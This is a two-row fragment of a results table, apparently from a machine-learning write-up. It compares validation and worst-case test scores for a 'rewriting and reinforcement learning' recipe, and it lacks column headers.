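| Rewriting and reinforcement learning, validation score | 0 | 5% | 46 | 64 | 62 ± 2 | 0.89 |
| **Worst case found:** the same recipe, new seeds, test score | 0 | 5% | 46 | 64 | 60 ± 1 | 0.78 |
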